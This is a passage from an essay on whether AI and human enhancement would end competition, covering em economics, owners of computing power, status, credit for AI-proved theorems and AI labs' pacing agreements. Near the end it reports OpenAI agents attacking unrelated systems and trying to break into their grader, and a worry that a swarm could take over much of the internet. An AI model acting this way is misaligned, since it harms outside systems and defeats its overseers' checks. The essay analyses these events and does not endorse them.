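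This economy produces far more than today's, yet most of its inhabitants work hard for a subsistence wage. Competition continues because the population grows until it uses up the extra output. A society could prevent this growth by limiting copying, but it would have to enforce the limit against everyone who could profit from making another copy.

Hanson also expects most ems to be copies of a few exceptionally productive people. Differences between people would then matter enormously during the short time when companies were choosing whom to scan. An enhancement that helped someone get chosen could be worth more than any in Sparrow's rat race, but people scanned too late, or never, would get nothing from it.

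### Land, computing power and their owners

Suppose three people have $1 million, $2 million and $3 million to spend on the only house on a lake. The richest person gets it for just over $2 million. If machines make all three ten times as rich, the same person gets it for just over $20 million. Greater wealth doesn't reduce this rivalry and may intensify it, since people who spend less on food and cars have more left for houses.

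Technology can reduce competition for some places by providing substitutes. Faster transport would make more distant lakes convenient, and some people might be happy with a simulated one, so fewer people would compete for any one lake. Neither would reduce competition for a house next door to a particular friend.

The way people come to be the highest bidder would change. Today a talented surgeon can outbid someone who inherited a modest fortune. In Restrepo's economy, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, so a person's holdings matter much more than their skill. Hanson thinks the em economy might double every month or so. An investment of $1,000 that kept pace would grow to about $4 million in a year, and one of $100,000 to about $400 million. Someone with no investments would still have none, however good their memory was, so parents who wanted to give a child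 an advantage would do better to buy shares than to select an embryo.

As remedies, Restrepo suggests taxing the gains to pay everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing out what it earns. If output per person grew tenfold, nearly all of it went to the owners of computing power, and the public owned a tenth of that power, each person's annual payment would roughly equal today's average output per person. People could live well on this without working, provided they had enough political influence to keep the arrangement in place.

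### Status, and the credit for a theorem

Status is a purely positional good, so no amount of production can raise everyone's status at once. Sparrow argues that people care about status in every society, though its sources vary. In capitalist societies the main source is wealth, and he expects good enhancements to become a further sign of status. Work is another source. Restrepo argues that jobs have given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped working, and that AGI would take this away.

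Competition for status might still become gentler, because people with more free time could create more hobbies, sports and clubs in which to do well. If everyone were ranked in 20 unrelated activities, 88 percent of people would be in the top tenth of at least one ($1 - 0.9^{20}$), compared with 10 percent in a single ranking. This would help only if people cared more about rankings in their own activities than about one that everybody shares, such as wealth.

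Mathematics in 2026 is a hard test for the idea that human competition would end, because AI took over much of the field's most prestigious work and mathematicians still cared who got the credit. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

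The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) covers the dispute. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, 2026).

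People could still compete to be the first to prove a theorem, since only one group can be first no matter how easy proofs become. They would not have to compete to use the theorem, because any number of people can use it at once.

It is less clear whether human ability still decided the outcome. If Buckmaster is right, the agents depended on an idea from a team that included people, so human insight was still worth having and protecting. If OpenAI is right, its agents needed no such help. The Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation, is a clearer case. OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October, and Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

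Access to thousands of AI agents may now matter more to a young mathematician than an enhanced memory. Enhancement would still help in contests that bar machines, as school mathematics olympiads could. Research has no such rule, and rejecting correct proofs because they came from machines would defeat much of its purpose.

### Political power without workers

Abundance can't remove rivalry for political power either. In a town with 100 voters, giving everybody a second vote gives nobody more influence. When two groups want opposite laws, at least one has to lose or compromise.

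But the source of power could change. Governments and employers have had to consider ordinary people's interests partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but would barely be affected in an AGI world. A general strike would then be no threat. People might keep their votes and legal rights, but they would lose one way of defending them, and the owners of the machines would gain power even if no laws changed.

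### Rivalry between firms and states

Those who control the technology might keep competing because of a security dilemma, an idea McIntosh applied in 2010 to human enhancement by states, firms and powerful individuals. In a security dilemma, one country arms itself for defence, its neighbours can't be sure of its intentions and arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. For example, the American military research agency DARPA had looked for ways to keep soldiers mentally sharp for at least 96 hours without sleep. A rival that learned of such a programme would have reason to start its own, even if it disliked the idea.

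McIntosh concludes that attempts at regulation will almost certainly fail and that a singularity would not end politics. The first to adopt the new technology would have a large advantage for as long as they controlled their machines. The conclusion about regulation seems too strong, since McIntosh also describes how the nuclear powers learned to control their own forces and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

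AI companies now face a similar dilemma. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress all the same. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

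- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step matters because a company may be willing to slow down only if it can check that others are doing so. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A company then does better by slowing down if it is more than 71 percent sure the other will too, and evaluators could provide that confidence. But if racing alone were worth 12, the companies would be in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two job applicants with the pill. Evaluators would then not be enough, and governments would have to punish companies that raced.

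*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators within a day. Going further raises legal problems, because rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making an illegal agreement of this kind (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei wants a narrow exemption from American competition law for safety talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

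Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. A leading company has something to gain from an agreement that makes it harder for others to overtake it. That is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has since chosen on its own to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. That is longer than the 16 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's release of a comparable model, so the delay could cost Anthropic its lead. Its shares still rose about 7 percent that morning, which is weak evidence that investors will tolerate some restraint.

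Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. If everyone obeyed it, such a rule would prevent a mathematical singularity by setting a minimum time between generations. If each generation doubled capability, a 90-day wait would limit growth to about 16-fold a year and a 60-day wait to about 64-fold. A 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings a year, or about 67-million-fold growth, so training time would be the limit in practice. Companies might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much more powerful model.

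Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the field in order to raise its safety standards. A company that does this encourages its rivals to copy its precautions, but also to race it to superintelligence.

Rivalry between states limits how much they can slow AI development. Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A policy paper Anthropic published in May similarly argues that democracies must lead and should protect their advantage in computing power. A Chinese strategist could use the same reasoning to justify catching up, as McIntosh's argument would predict. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because the American models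 that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than it seems, though Chinese companies' own research would continue.

### AI systems as competitors

So far the rivals have all been people or the organisations they run. McIntosh adds that if the first adopters lose control of their machines, the advantage passes to the machines. The agents in the OpenAI incident behaved a little like a competing group. By Amodei's account, they sacrificed themselves for the swarm's success and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

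AI systems with different goals would also have reasons to compete with one another, since a chip that runs one system's calculations can't run another's at the same time. The systems might bargain instead of fighting, but people would have a say only if they still owned or controlled something the systems needed.
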